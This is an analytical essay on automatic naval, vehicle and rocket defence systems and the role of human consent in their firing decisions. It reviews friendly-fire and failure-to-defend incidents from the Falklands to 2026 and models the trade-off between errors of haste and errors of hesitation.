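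NAVSEA, the US Navy command that builds and maintains ships, describes these guns as made for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". This is true of aiming but less clearly true of the decision to fire. A missile travelling at 290 metres per second takes about 51 seconds to get from 18.5 km to 3.6 km, and one at 850 metres per second takes about 18. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a naval training text, describes a manual mode in which the display shows a recommendation to fire and the operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, the software fires the gun and the operator can only override it.

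A crew could therefore require human consent before the gun fires at a lone subsonic missile. The argument for automatic mode is that the gun is meant for missiles that the other defences missed, perhaps because they were engaging several others. Often the officers have already judged the missile hostile and fired interceptors at it, so requiring them to approve the gun as well would add little.

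Goalkeeper, a Dutch 30-millimetre gun made by Thales, also runs the whole sequence automatically, including the choice of the next target. Simpson (1989), in *Goalkeeper*, explains that one radar follows up to 30 objects while another tracks the most threatening one, which the computer picks by distance, speed and direction. Phalanx at that time could not search while tracking. Goalkeeper can also check whether an aircraft is friendly, according to Seaforces Online's *Goalkeeper CIWS*. NavWeaps reports an estimate that Goalkeeper can deal with two pairs of sea-skimming missiles five seconds apart. An operator who needs eight seconds per target could not approve those shots one by one.

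On 30 January 2024 USS Gravely became the first American ship to use the Phalanx gun against a Houthi weapon. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, announced the interception without mentioning the gun. Earlier interceptions had taken place at eight miles or more, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*, which drew on CNN's reporting. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives the speed of such missiles as around 1,100 km/h. At that speed, a missile eight miles from the ship is about 42 seconds away, and one a mile from the ship is about 5 seconds away. The official who confirmed the use of the gun to Ziezulewicz would not explain why the ship had not used a longer-range weapon. It is unclear from public accounts whether Phalanx was in automatic mode.

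USS Thomas Hudner had a similar escape in June 2025 while defending Israel. After one of its missiles hit a drone less than a mile away, the crew found a second one behind it, too close for missiles. According to Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026), the combat management system selected the five-inch deck gun, which hit the drone with its third shot a few hundred feet from the ship. An officer may still have ordered the shots, since selecting a weapon is a separate step from firing it.

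### Accidents with Phalanx

On 25 February 1991, off Kuwait, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff, the radar-reflecting material that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse incoming missiles. About four rounds hit the Missouri, two to three miles away. One went through the outer metal and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

Accounts differ on how this happened. The US Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* places it during a real attack, in which a British destroyer shot down an Iraqi missile, and calls it a malfunction of the gun in automatic mode. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that day, after the crew of another British destroyer saw smoke from a burning oil well and warned of a missile. The Missouri released chaff, and Jarrett's gun locked on to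 the chaff. If so, there was no missile, and the error began with the crew's false warning. Either way, the gun fired at a drifting cloud that its speed test should have excluded.

During an exercise off Virginia in October 1989, fire from the Phalanx on USS El Paso accidentally struck another American ship, USS Iwo Jima, killing Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley and injuring another sailor.

In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 Intruder that was towing a target for its gunners west of Hawaii. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese official said the tow cable was 100 metres long. The target had the same speed and course as the jet, so the three tests could not have told them apart. The radar locked on to the jet. Both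 aviators ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up.

The Japanese investigation found that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone contacted the jet to confirm its position, and it faulted the captain for not noticing, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). Early reports had blamed the machine. The gun was under manual control, according to NavWeaps, so Phalanx needed the officer's approval to fire, and the officer approved firing at the wrong object. A radio call to the pilot would have provided information that the radar could not. Later versions of Phalanx have cameras that let an operator see what the gun is pointing at.

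### Active protection for vehicles

Active protection systems destroy or deflect an anti-tank weapon just before it hits a vehicle. Trophy, developed by the Israeli company Rafael, is the best known, and the US Army fits it to Abrams tanks. According to the maker's brochure, Leonardo DRS's *Trophy* (2023), a radar detects and classifies the incoming object, and a computer tracks it, calculates where to intercept it and alerts the crew. If the object endangers the vehicle, the system launches a countermeasure that hits it a short distance away.

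A grenade fired from 100 metres away arrives in half a second. Even a simple human reaction would take nearly half of that time, and the countermeasure also needs time to reach the grenade.

When a round arrives too quickly for the crew to react, requiring their consent to fire would leave the tank undefended, and giving them a veto would amount to fully automatic fire. The alert only informs them of the attack. A guided missile fired from 3 km away at 250 metres per second takes about 12 seconds to arrive, so a crew warned at launch might have time to stop the system from firing. But they would have little reason to, since almost nothing friendly flies straight at a tank at that speed.

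Soldiers on foot beside the vehicle are most at risk from the system. They may be hit by pieces of the countermeasure or by the warhead when it breaks up or explodes. DOT&E notes that Bradley fighting vehicles fitted with Iron Fist, another Israeli system, are meant to support infantry on foot, so soldiers will often be nearby. According to DOT&E's *Active Protection Systems (APS) Program*, a successful interception can still damage the vehicle or injure its crew.

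Engineers reduce the danger through design. Leonardo DRS says Trophy uses a non-explosive countermeasure, ignores weapons that will miss the vehicle, and lets users define the zones it protects. Commanders manage the remaining danger by keeping soldiers at a distance, warning them when the system is on, and switching it off when they must work near the vehicle.

A simple calculation shows when switching it off makes sense. Let r be the chance that someone fires a rocket that would hit the vehicle during a patrol, and f the chance that the system fires at nothing. Let H be the total harm from a rocket that hits, including harm to the crew, and K the harm from an interception. If every interception works, leaving the system on does less harm when:

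K/H < r/(r + f)

Suppose f is 0.1%. If r is 5%, the system should be on only if an interception does less than 98% as much harm as a hit. If r is 0.01%, that threshold falls to about 9%. A commander in a street battle and one escorting aid through a quiet town could reasonably make opposite choices, but both have to choose before anyone fires.

### Rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs

In 2004 the US Army's chief of staff asked for a better way to protect troops in Iraq from mortars and rockets. The result was C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), which connects a land-based Phalanx to radars that detect incoming rounds and locate where they were fired from. The first two systems reached Iraq in 2005. By 2008 there were more than 30 in the region, and a spokesman for the manufacturer credited C-RAM with defeating 105 attacks, according to NavWeaps.

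C-RAM fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves if they miss, because the naval gun's solid metal rounds would have fallen on the base or its neighbours. The explosive rounds take 3.7 seconds to travel 2 km. Under the earlier assumptions, a crew has between 4 and 20 seconds to decide whether to fire at a mortar bomb. The main danger on a busy base is hitting a friendly helicopter, so operators follow the air traffic and clear the gun to fire only when the line of fire is free. They judge the airspace rather than the target, and they can do most of that work before an attack.

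C-RAM also sets off strobe lights to warn people to take cover. The warning can be fully automatic because a false alarm causes a few minutes of disruption, whereas a burst of fire at a helicopter could kill everyone aboard. People in the path of a mortar bomb can also take cover during the seconds an operator spends checking for aircraft.

Iron Dome, which Israel has used since 2011, protects towns with guided missiles instead of a gun. Its radar tracks a rocket after launch, and its computer predicts where the rocket will land. If the rocket is heading for open ground, the system recommends no interception. Otherwise it calculates an intercept point, and an operator can approve launching an interceptor or the system can launch one automatically.

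The prediction depends on the rocket following a ballistic arc. For a rocket launched at 45 degrees, ignoring air resistance, the range is v²/g, where v is the launch speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. A 1% error in speed therefore moves the predicted impact point by about 2% of the range, or 400 metres for a rocket that flies 20 km. The radar can correct the estimate as the rocket flies, but waiting for a better estimate leaves less time to intercept it. Someone must therefore decide beforehand how much error to allow for when a rocket seems likely to land, for example, 300 metres outside a town.

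Ignoring harmless rockets also leaves operators with fewer decisions to make. Suppose 60 rockets arrive together, 40 of them heading for open ground, and the crew has 40 seconds. If each decision takes 8 seconds, the crew needs four operators to approve shots at the other 20 rockets, but would need twelve to consider all 60.

People decide what counts as open ground, and they can get it wrong. In 2014 civil rights groups petitioned Israel's Supreme Court because the defences treated unrecognized Bedouin villages in the Negev desert as open areas. The decision not to intercept a rocket headed for one of these villages came from a map drawn before launch. Iron Dome can also fire when there is no rocket. In March 2018 it launched about twenty interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza. The army attributed this to over-sensitive settings.

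Heavy attacks since 2023 have visibly changed the problem, but their effect on the operator's role is less clear. On 7 October 2023 Hamas fired thousands of rockets within hours, far too many for operators to consider each one at length. Israel has not published how often its crews used automatic fire that day or in the war that followed.

Unlike a rocket on a ballistic arc, a drone can turn, so its current course doesn't reveal where it will land. It may also look like a friendly drone on radar. In October 2024 a Hezbollah drone hit an Israeli army base near Binyamina without setting off sirens, killing four soldiers. Operators may have more time to respond to drones than to rockets but find them harder to identify, so automation that works against ballistic rockets cannot simply take over.

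### The three groups compared

| | Ship guns | Vehicle protection | Rocket and mortar defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Anti-ship missiles | Grenades and anti-tank missiles | Rockets, shells and mortar bombs |
| Time for a decision | About 18 to 51 s from detection to opening fire, less equipment time | None for a grenade from 100 m | 4–20 s for a mortar bomb, 17–49 s for a short-range rocket |
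| Human act | Choose the mode and speed limits, then fire manually or override | Switch the system on and set its zones | Clear the airspace, approve launches or allow automatic fire, and set the protected areas |
| Worst error | Shooting down a crewed aircraft or hitting another ship | Killing soldiers or civilians beside the vehicle | Hitting a friendly aircraft, or ignoring a rocket that lands on people |

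The times for ship guns assume that the radar detects the missile at 18.5 km.

### Why automatic defence draws less objection

Automatic air defence is well established and common. Bode and Watts count at least 89 militaries that use air-defence systems, and attribute the lack of objection to an assumption that strict limits keep these systems under human control. Stop Killer Robots' *Keeping Control* (2021) records Britain's argument that existing highly automated weapons do not belong in the debate on autonomous weapons.

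Need is also part of the explanation. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), a report by AIV and CAVV, two bodies that advise the Dutch government, calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons but accepts that people react too slowly to some incoming weapons. It gives a hypersonic missile as an example, but a grenade is a better one, because a hypersonic glider detected at 300 km leaves more than two minutes to respond.

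The need for speed doesn't by itself make automatic fire acceptable, because an army could claim the same need when attacking. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes three means of human control: limits on the weapon and its targets, control over the surroundings, and the way people work with the machine. For these defences, that approach suggests five features to test: a materiel target, a recognizable signature, a fixed place, short range, and people aboard who can switch the system off.

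A missile carries no people, so a correct shot at one kills no one. But General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close In Weapon System* (2024) also lists aircraft, helicopters and small boats as targets, and these can have people aboard. If the gun fires automatically at a crewed boat, the objection to letting machines kill people applies even when the boat is hostile and the software has made no mistake.

Defending against a projectile can also lead to an attack on whoever fired it. Trophy reports the shooter's position to the vehicle's crew. NavWeaps describes a C-RAM network that fired at the incoming round and sent an armed drone to kill the people who had launched it. Firing automatically at a mortar bomb does not justify firing automatically at the mortar crew, because they are people, they may have moved, and the defender has more time to decide whether to attack them.

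Anti-ship missiles, grenades and mortar bombs move in ways that few harmless objects do. The weaker this difference is, the more often automatic defences will fire at the wrong object. The Yugiri's target and the jet towing it moved in the same way, and a stream of bullets resembled rockets to Iron Dome's sensors. Small drones lack a distinctive signature because both sides often fly similar models. Shooting down a friendly drone wastes equipment but kills nobody, so a commander might accept more mistakes with drones than with crewed aircraft. The commander would have to stop accepting them wherever the system could mistake a helicopter for a small drone.

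A crew defending one base can learn the local flight routes and close part of the airspace. A ship moves, but the water around it is often empty, and the gun stays with the crew. A tank in a town has neither advantage. Trophy is tolerable there mainly because it acts very close to the vehicle and only against an object about to hit it. The Israeli Harpy drone dives into radars, which are materiel targets with a recognizable signature, but it searches for them over a wide area, so its operators may not know who is standing beside the radar it finds. AIV and CAVV nevertheless class Harpy as partially autonomous and think that such weapons can be under meaningful human control, so not everyone would require a fixed location.

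A short range limits how many people a mistake can harm, but rounds remain dangerous beyond their effective range. Phalanx's naval rounds are effective to about 1.5 km but can travel 5.5 km, which is why Jarrett's gun could damage the Missouri. Patriot has a much longer range, which is partly why it endangered so many friendly aircraft in 2003. Janes reports that the Dutch navy planned to replace Goalkeeper with guided missiles and shells. A longer range gives a crew more time before impact, but it also makes it more likely that a wrongly chosen target is not on an attack course.

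People aboard a ship or vehicle can notice that something is wrong and switch the system off. They can also misjudge, as when USS Stark's crew left its Phalanx on standby before two Iraqi missiles struck in 1987. If a navy put the same gun on an uncrewed ship, an operator ashore might see a friendly aircraft on the screen but be unable to stop the gun because the data link had failed. With no crew to save, the navy would also lose its strongest reason for accepting the risk to the aircraft. The gun should therefore wait for the operator's consent, even if that means losing the ship.

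Being able to switch the system off protects the people aboard better than those outside. An infantryman beside a tank bears much of the risk from Trophy but has no switch, and the pilot of the A-6 had none either. Their safety depends on when the commander chooses to activate the system and on the criteria it applies.

These features also help in different ways. A recognizable signature makes mistakes rarer. Targeting materiel rather than people makes even a correct shot less troubling. Short range and a controlled location limit who can be hurt. Someone who can switch the system off can prevent a second mistake but often not the first, because Phalanx fires 75 rounds a second.

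Bode and Watts argue that decades of automatic air defence have made a reduced human role seem normal, without governments ever openly agreeing to it. Testing the features separately is one way to resist this shift. For example, a navy can let a Phalanx gun fire automatically at missiles but require an operator to approve every shot the same gun fires at a boat or helicopter.

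## Errors of haste and errors of hesitation

A crew may hit a friendly aircraft if it puts its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, or lose the ship if it leaves the gun on standby. Other defences carry the same risks. An error of haste is firing at something that is not attacking, when a check might still have exposed the mistake. An error of hesitation is failing to use a defence against a real attack while there is still time. In the earlier model of consent and veto, these errors are the friendly tracks engaged and the hostile tracks let through.

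### Ships that did not defend themselves

On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets each fired an Exocet, a sea-skimming anti-ship missile. One missile hit the British destroyer HMS Sheffield and killed 20 people. The Royal Navy's board of inquiry found that the anti-air warfare officer had left the operations room for a coffee and that his assistant had gone to the toilet. The ship was also sending a satellite message, which blocked the receiver that should have detected the jets' radar.

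Another destroyer, HMS Glasgow, did detect the jets and warned the rest of the force. After several earlier false alarms, the staff coordinating air defence from the carrier HMS Invincible took the warning for another. On Sheffield, the officer left in charge of the operations room did not react. The anti-air warfare officer returned but believed that the jets could not reach the ship. Nobody called the captain, sent the crew to action stations or fired chaff to confuse the missile. Glasgow's crew had the same few minutes and did fire chaff.

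On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a radar plane told the American frigate USS Stark about an Iraqi jet roughly an hour before it attacked. Iraq was not at war with the United States, and its pilots often flew down the Gulf to hit ships trading with Iran, so Stark's officers expected this one to pass. The pilot fired two Exocet missiles, the first from about 22 nautical miles away, and it took just over two minutes to reach the ship. Nobody on board noticed the launch, and a lookout saw the missile only seconds before it struck. Both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died.

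Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the US Navy's investigation, found that the crew had used neither weapons nor decoys. The Phalanx gun was on standby, but switching it to automatic might not have saved the ship. The gun is at the stern on frigates of that class, and the missiles came from ahead. The superstructure blocked its aim in that direction, so the crew would have had to turn the ship first.

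On 14 July 2006 a Hezbollah missile launched from the Lebanese coast hit the Israeli corvette INS Hanit about 10 nautical miles off Beirut and killed four sailors. A subsonic missile covers that distance in about a minute. Hanit carried interceptor missiles, a Phalanx gun and jamming equipment, but the crew had not fully activated them. The Israeli navy's inquiry found that the officers did not think Hezbollah had anti-ship missiles, although an intelligence officer had raised the possibility years before. Press accounts gave a second reason, that automatic fire might have brought down one of the many Israeli aircraft nearby.

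These crews did not believe that an attack was coming. None of them ran out of time while deciding whether to shoot. Automatic fire may not solve this problem, because someone has to switch it on beforehand, and an officer who expects no attack has little reason to do so.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. Flight 655 had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. According to Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation, the captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire.

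The first mistake was to attribute a military identification code to the airliner. The airliner was sending a civilian code, but an operator also picked up a military one and linked it to the F-14, a fighter that Iran flew. The military reply probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the identification query pointed at the airport as the airliner flew away. Other sailors then treated the track as an F-14. The ship broadcast warnings, but the airliner's crew could not hear those on the military frequency and may not have realised that the others were meant for them.

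Several people in the combat information centre, the room from which a crew fights the ship, then reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards them. The ship's data tapes show that the aircraft climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit, at about 380 knots and inside a civil air route. Fogarty's report suggests that stress, task fixation and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The crew expected an attack and interpreted the data to fit that expectation.

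The computer had the correct altitude, but the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. An operator had to read the altitude, wait, and compare it with the next reading. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended changes to both the display and training. Extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to read the altitude again. An aircraft approaching at 380 knots comes about 6 km closer in 30 seconds, and the cruiser fired when the airliner was still about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) away.

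Rogers also knew about the attack on Stark fourteen months earlier. After it, the US Navy had stressed to its captains their duty to defend their ships. This made holding fire look more dangerous, though it does not explain the misread altitude.

### Patriot in 2003 and Flight 752

The Vincennes crew misidentified the aircraft even though their computer had it right. In Kuwait on 23 March 2003, by contrast, a Patriot battery's computer wrongly classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile diving at the battery, which shot down the jet and killed both aviators. The crew had sent an identification query and got no answer, probably because of a fault on the jet. The British board of inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide.

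Shukla (2026), an officer in the Indian Air Force, points out in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* that no one expected Iraq to use such missiles in that area. Shukla argues that a deliberate pause might have let the system reclassify the track or let the crew check it by other means. The crew was unlikely to manage such a check, because the battery lacked the equipment to receive a wider picture of the airspace. Reclassification was more realistic, since a jet on its way to land soon stops flying like a missile.

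The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot, warned by the jet's equipment, fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody. On 2 April a Patriot battery launched interceptors at a false ballistic missile track, as described earlier, and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and nothing to check the computer against, whereas the battery that shot down the F/A-18 fired before anyone knew there was a decision to take.

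The Defense Science Board blamed the Patriot losses on the shortcomings of the system described earlier more than on individual operators.

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, minutes after take-off, and killed all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American bases in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected cruise missiles in return. According to the final report of Iran's accident investigators, the missile unit's crew had moved it without realigning its radar, which left its bearings wrong by 107 degrees. As a result, the airliner appeared to be flying towards the capital when it was climbing away from the airport.

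The operator tried to report the target to a command centre, but the message did not get through. The unit's procedures barred firing without approval, but the operator fired anyway. An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide. The report's timings suggest somewhat longer, but less than a minute.

A Canadian government team that reviewed the evidence found no sign of a premeditated attack, but judged Iran's account incomplete and held senior officials responsible as well as the operator. The officials had put the air defences on alert but left the airspace open to civil flights. Closing it would have protected the airliner better than giving the operator another ten seconds to decide, because the airliner's safety would not have depended on the operator identifying it correctly.

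### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two interceptors at two F/A-18F fighters that were coming in to land on the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for Houthi cruise missiles. One interceptor destroyed a jet just after its two aviators ejected, and the other narrowly missed the second jet. All four aviators survived. The US Navy published its investigation on 4 December 2025, with many passages blacked out.

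Gettysburg directed air defence for the carrier group but had seldom sailed with it. The two had operated together on seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. The cruiser took no part in planning that night's strike on Yemen. Shukla adds that its crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defensive fighters and the zones where ships and fighters might both shoot.

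The coded identification query and Link 16, a radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, should have shown the crew which aircraft were friendly, but both had been failing for weeks. According to Shukla, the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven identification failures a day in the preceding week and five more in the last five hours, which nobody reported to the carrier group. Some faults left old data on the screen. Link 16 dropped out at about 18:00 Zulu (Greenwich time) and came back just after 21:00.

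The Houthis answered the strike with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew had expected, so the carrier group used some of its returning jets as extra defensive fighters. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called superiors to say so, according to Air Force Times. Later in the evening, observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed, but several were still in the air, including the two F/A-18Fs.

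After the watch changed, the team on duty did not know that the identification system was not working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, and the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage to protect it. The radar plane overhead had radar trouble too.

At 23:23 Zulu the cruiser detected two tracks, which appeared on its screens as "unknown". The officer responsible for air defence, the tactical action officer and the captain dealt with them. The crew announced the engagement by radio as self-defence and launched the first interceptor at 23:24 in Shukla's chronology, or 23:25 in Air Force Times' account. They fired the second about 40 seconds later. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

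The aviators in the first jet saw the launch and thought the interceptor was chasing a drone. They ejected when it turned towards them. The aviators in the second jet saw the explosion, switched on the afterburners and watched the next interceptor follow them until its motor burned out and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. Someone said on the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, an officer on the carrier group's staff, did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

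The investigators judged Hodges' decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available. They said he had a poor grasp of the situation and his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, staying silent about doubts and trusting the ship's technology too much. Hodges handed over command on 30 January 2025, which *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) describes as the end of a tour. The Navy has not said publicly whom it disciplined or how.

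Lack of time explains little of this. Watchstanders across the carrier group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to the findings quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The leading jet's height and speed support those findings. When the cruiser fired its first interceptor, the jet was at about 2,000 feet (610 metres) and 300 knots (154 metres per second). By the rule of thumb for the radar horizon, an aircraft at that height comes into view of an antenna at 25 metres from 122 km away, and the jet would take 13 minutes to cover that distance. The tracks appeared late, probably in part because of the reduced radar coverage, so the crew had only a minute or two.

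A sea-skimming missile also looks different from a jet flying at 610 metres. The invented Aegis rule in the earlier example fires only at tracks below 60 metres and faster than 200 metres per second, and would not have fired at either jet. The Navy's real rules are secret, and a Houthi cruise missile may climb or fly more slowly than the example assumes. But the comparison suggests that the officers judged the tracks by what they expected to see. The investigators used the phrase "expectation and false belief" to describe the crew's assumption that Link 16 and the identification system were working.

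The carrier group used command by negation, and the investigators found that the admiral in charge should have stopped Gettysburg from firing at the second jet. The admiral had about 40 seconds to learn of the first shot, realise it was a mistake and get an order through. The police officers in the experiment described earlier took 36 seconds on average just to understand an unfamiliar scenario and decide what to do. A superior who was already following the tracks might have managed it, but one who began only at the first launch probably would not have.

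Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, according to TWZ. A Navy official told reporters that the identification fault also affected other ships and that the software fix was still under way in December 2025. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives. Its summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), published by U.S. Fleet Forces Command, lists too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and, on the cruiser, a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake.

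### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about seven in the morning. All six aviators ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many people took to mean ground-launched missiles.

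Within a day the explanation changed. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited people familiar with the case who said that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. TWZ noted that the Wall Street Journal had three sources for the same account. The damage also fits. Photographs and videos seem to show an F-15E missing both tail fins, and a former fighter pilot thought a small heat-seeking missile from behind was the likely cause.

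An unverified video suggests that the Kuwaiti pilot was close enough to recognise at least one of the jets by eye, according to The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026). Normal practice is to send an identification query and, if there is no friendly reply, to look at the aircraft before firing. Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

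New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) treated a Kuwaiti Patriot as the more likely cause and used the case to warn about automated weapons. Later reporting does little to support that explanation. Neither government appears to have published a final inquiry by early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, updated after 10 September, still relied on CENTCOM's March statement. If the reports about the fighter are right, a person shot down three friendly aircraft, possibly in plain sight, with no automatic mode involved.

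A similar loss followed on 4 December 2026, when an American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz because of what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The pilot survived. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, reports that Iran had just launched drones and missiles in the area and that an investigation is open.

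### The cases compared

The last column is a judgement about what would most probably have changed the result.

| Case and deaths | Mode | Time available | Source of error | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Sheffield, 1982: 20 | Manual, no defence used | A few minutes from Glasgow's warning | Absent officers, a warning nobody believed | Automation, at least for decoys |
| USS Stark, 1987: 37 | Gun on standby | About 2 minutes from the first launch | Crew expected the jet to pass | Automation, if the gun could aim at the missiles |
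| INS Hanit, 2006: 4 | Defences not fully active | About 1 minute | Crew expected no missile, friendly aircraft nearby | Automation together with better identification |
| Iran Air 655, 1988: 290 | Captain's order | Under 4 minutes | Wrong code, misread altitude | Better identification and a clearer display |
| Tornado, 2003: 2 | Crew acted on the computer's label | About 1 minute | Wrong classification, no reply to the query | Better identification, or more time |
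| F/A-18, 2003: 1 | Automatic | Seconds | False track, misunderstood mode | Better identification and less automation |
| Flight 752, 2020: 176 | Operator fired without approval | 10 seconds to under a minute | Misaligned radar, failed message | Better identification, or more time to reach the command centre |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024: 0 | Captain's decision, system mode not public | 1–2 minutes | Faulty identification, false expectation | Better identification |
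| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026: 0 | Probably a fighter pilot | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly better identification |

More automation would have helped mainly in cases where crews did nothing, and better identification mainly in cases where they fired at the wrong target. INS Hanit needed both, because the crew could have left the ship's defences on more safely if they had been able to recognise Israeli aircraft reliably. The last column lists more time only twice, although every crew was under pressure.

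A short calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that a track is hostile, d the chance that a few more seconds would reveal a friendly track as friendly, and l the chance that the same delay costs the ship its interception of a hostile one. Let F be the harm of hitting a friendly aircraft and H the harm of letting a hostile weapon through. Waiting does less harm when:

F/H > pl / ((1 − p)d)

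Suppose 90% of tracks are hostile, and waiting identifies half of the friendly ones but loses 2% of the interceptions. Waiting is then better if hitting a friendly aircraft is more than 0.36 times as bad as letting a weapon through. If the target is a supersonic missile and waiting loses half of the interceptions, that threshold rises to 9.

The value of d matters as much as the time available. If the crew has no second source of information and waiting reveals only 5% of friendly tracks as friendly, the first threshold rises from 0.36 to 3.6. Gettysburg's officers could have called the carrier or asked the radar plane, so their d was fairly high. The battery that shot down the Tornado could do little except watch for a change in the track.

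Correcting one kind of error can produce the other. False alarms made people doubt Glasgow's warning in 1982. The attack on Stark made American captains readier to shoot. After the Patriot losses of 2003, the US Air Force took away the batteries' freedom to fire, which would have slowed them against a real missile. Shukla writes that the Gettysburg shootdown led to fewer flights and more restrictive air-defence procedures. Better identification is the only remedy in the table that reduces both kinds of error, but navies and armies have found it the hardest to deliver.

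### Are people the weak point?

Supporters of automation can point to most of these cases. People left the defences of three ships unready, misread a correct altitude on the Vincennes, and fired at jets that were too high and too slow to look much like sea-skimming missiles. Fatigue, which does not affect computers, may have played a part on Gettysburg, according to a Business Insider article on the investigation.

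But nearly every machine fault in the table also leads back to a person who designed, aligned or failed to repair something, so blaming people in general explains little. It is more useful to ask whether removing the operator would have prevented the error. It might have for Stark and Hanit, with the reservations about the blocked gun and the Israeli aircraft. For the Vincennes, it depends on the rule an automatic system would have followed. A system set to fire only at low, fast missiles would have spared an airliner at 13,000 feet, but one set to fire at any approaching track labelled hostile would have shot it down sooner, because the crew had already given it that label.

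Removing the operator would have made matters worse in the Patriot losses. The computer had labelled both tracks as missiles, and in the F/A-18 case it could launch without anyone's approval. Automatic fire would not have saved Flight 752 either if it had relied on the same misaligned radar. Automation removes the risk of panic, but it repeats a wrong measurement every time, and any ship or battery with the same software may repeat it too. The identification fault on Gettysburg was also found on other ships.

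Inquiries also tend to make the human share of an error look larger. Military investigators have to decide who was responsible, and they usually start with the person who gave the order. The Gettysburg investigators put most of the blame on the captain, yet the Navy spent $55 million on the software. Both responses can be right, because the captain made a poor decision with bad information, and a better captain might have noticed how bad it was.

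### Does human judgement prevent disasters?

The record gives limited support to critics of automatic fire, who argue that a person catches mistakes a machine would carry through. People gave or accepted the order to fire at Flight 655, the Tornado, Flight 752 and the two F/A-18Fs. Most had between one and four minutes, longer than the 10 to 35 seconds in which a trained officer can usually apply a familiar rule, and they still got it wrong. Having a person decide did not help when that person shared the false belief of everyone else in the room or had only the computer's label to go on.

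The captain of USS Sides, an American frigate near the Vincennes, watched the same airliner on radar and judged that it was no threat. He was not in a gun battle and had not heard the other crew's reports of a diving F-14. His outside opinion was more useful than another from inside the Vincennes, but nobody asked for it in time. Gettysburg's crew did not fire on the third friendly aircraft, though public accounts do not explain whether someone recognised it or the crew had not yet reached the point of firing.

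Averted errors are hard to count because they rarely leave a public trace. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 engagements, 50 of them against friendly aircraft, and operators stop 48 of those. The other two aircraft are lost, and an inquiry into each loss finds that a person approved a wrong shot. Someone who read only the inquiries would see those two failures and not the 48 errors, 96% of the total, that operators caught. The public record is biased against machines too, because correct automatic interceptions also seldom lead to inquiries.

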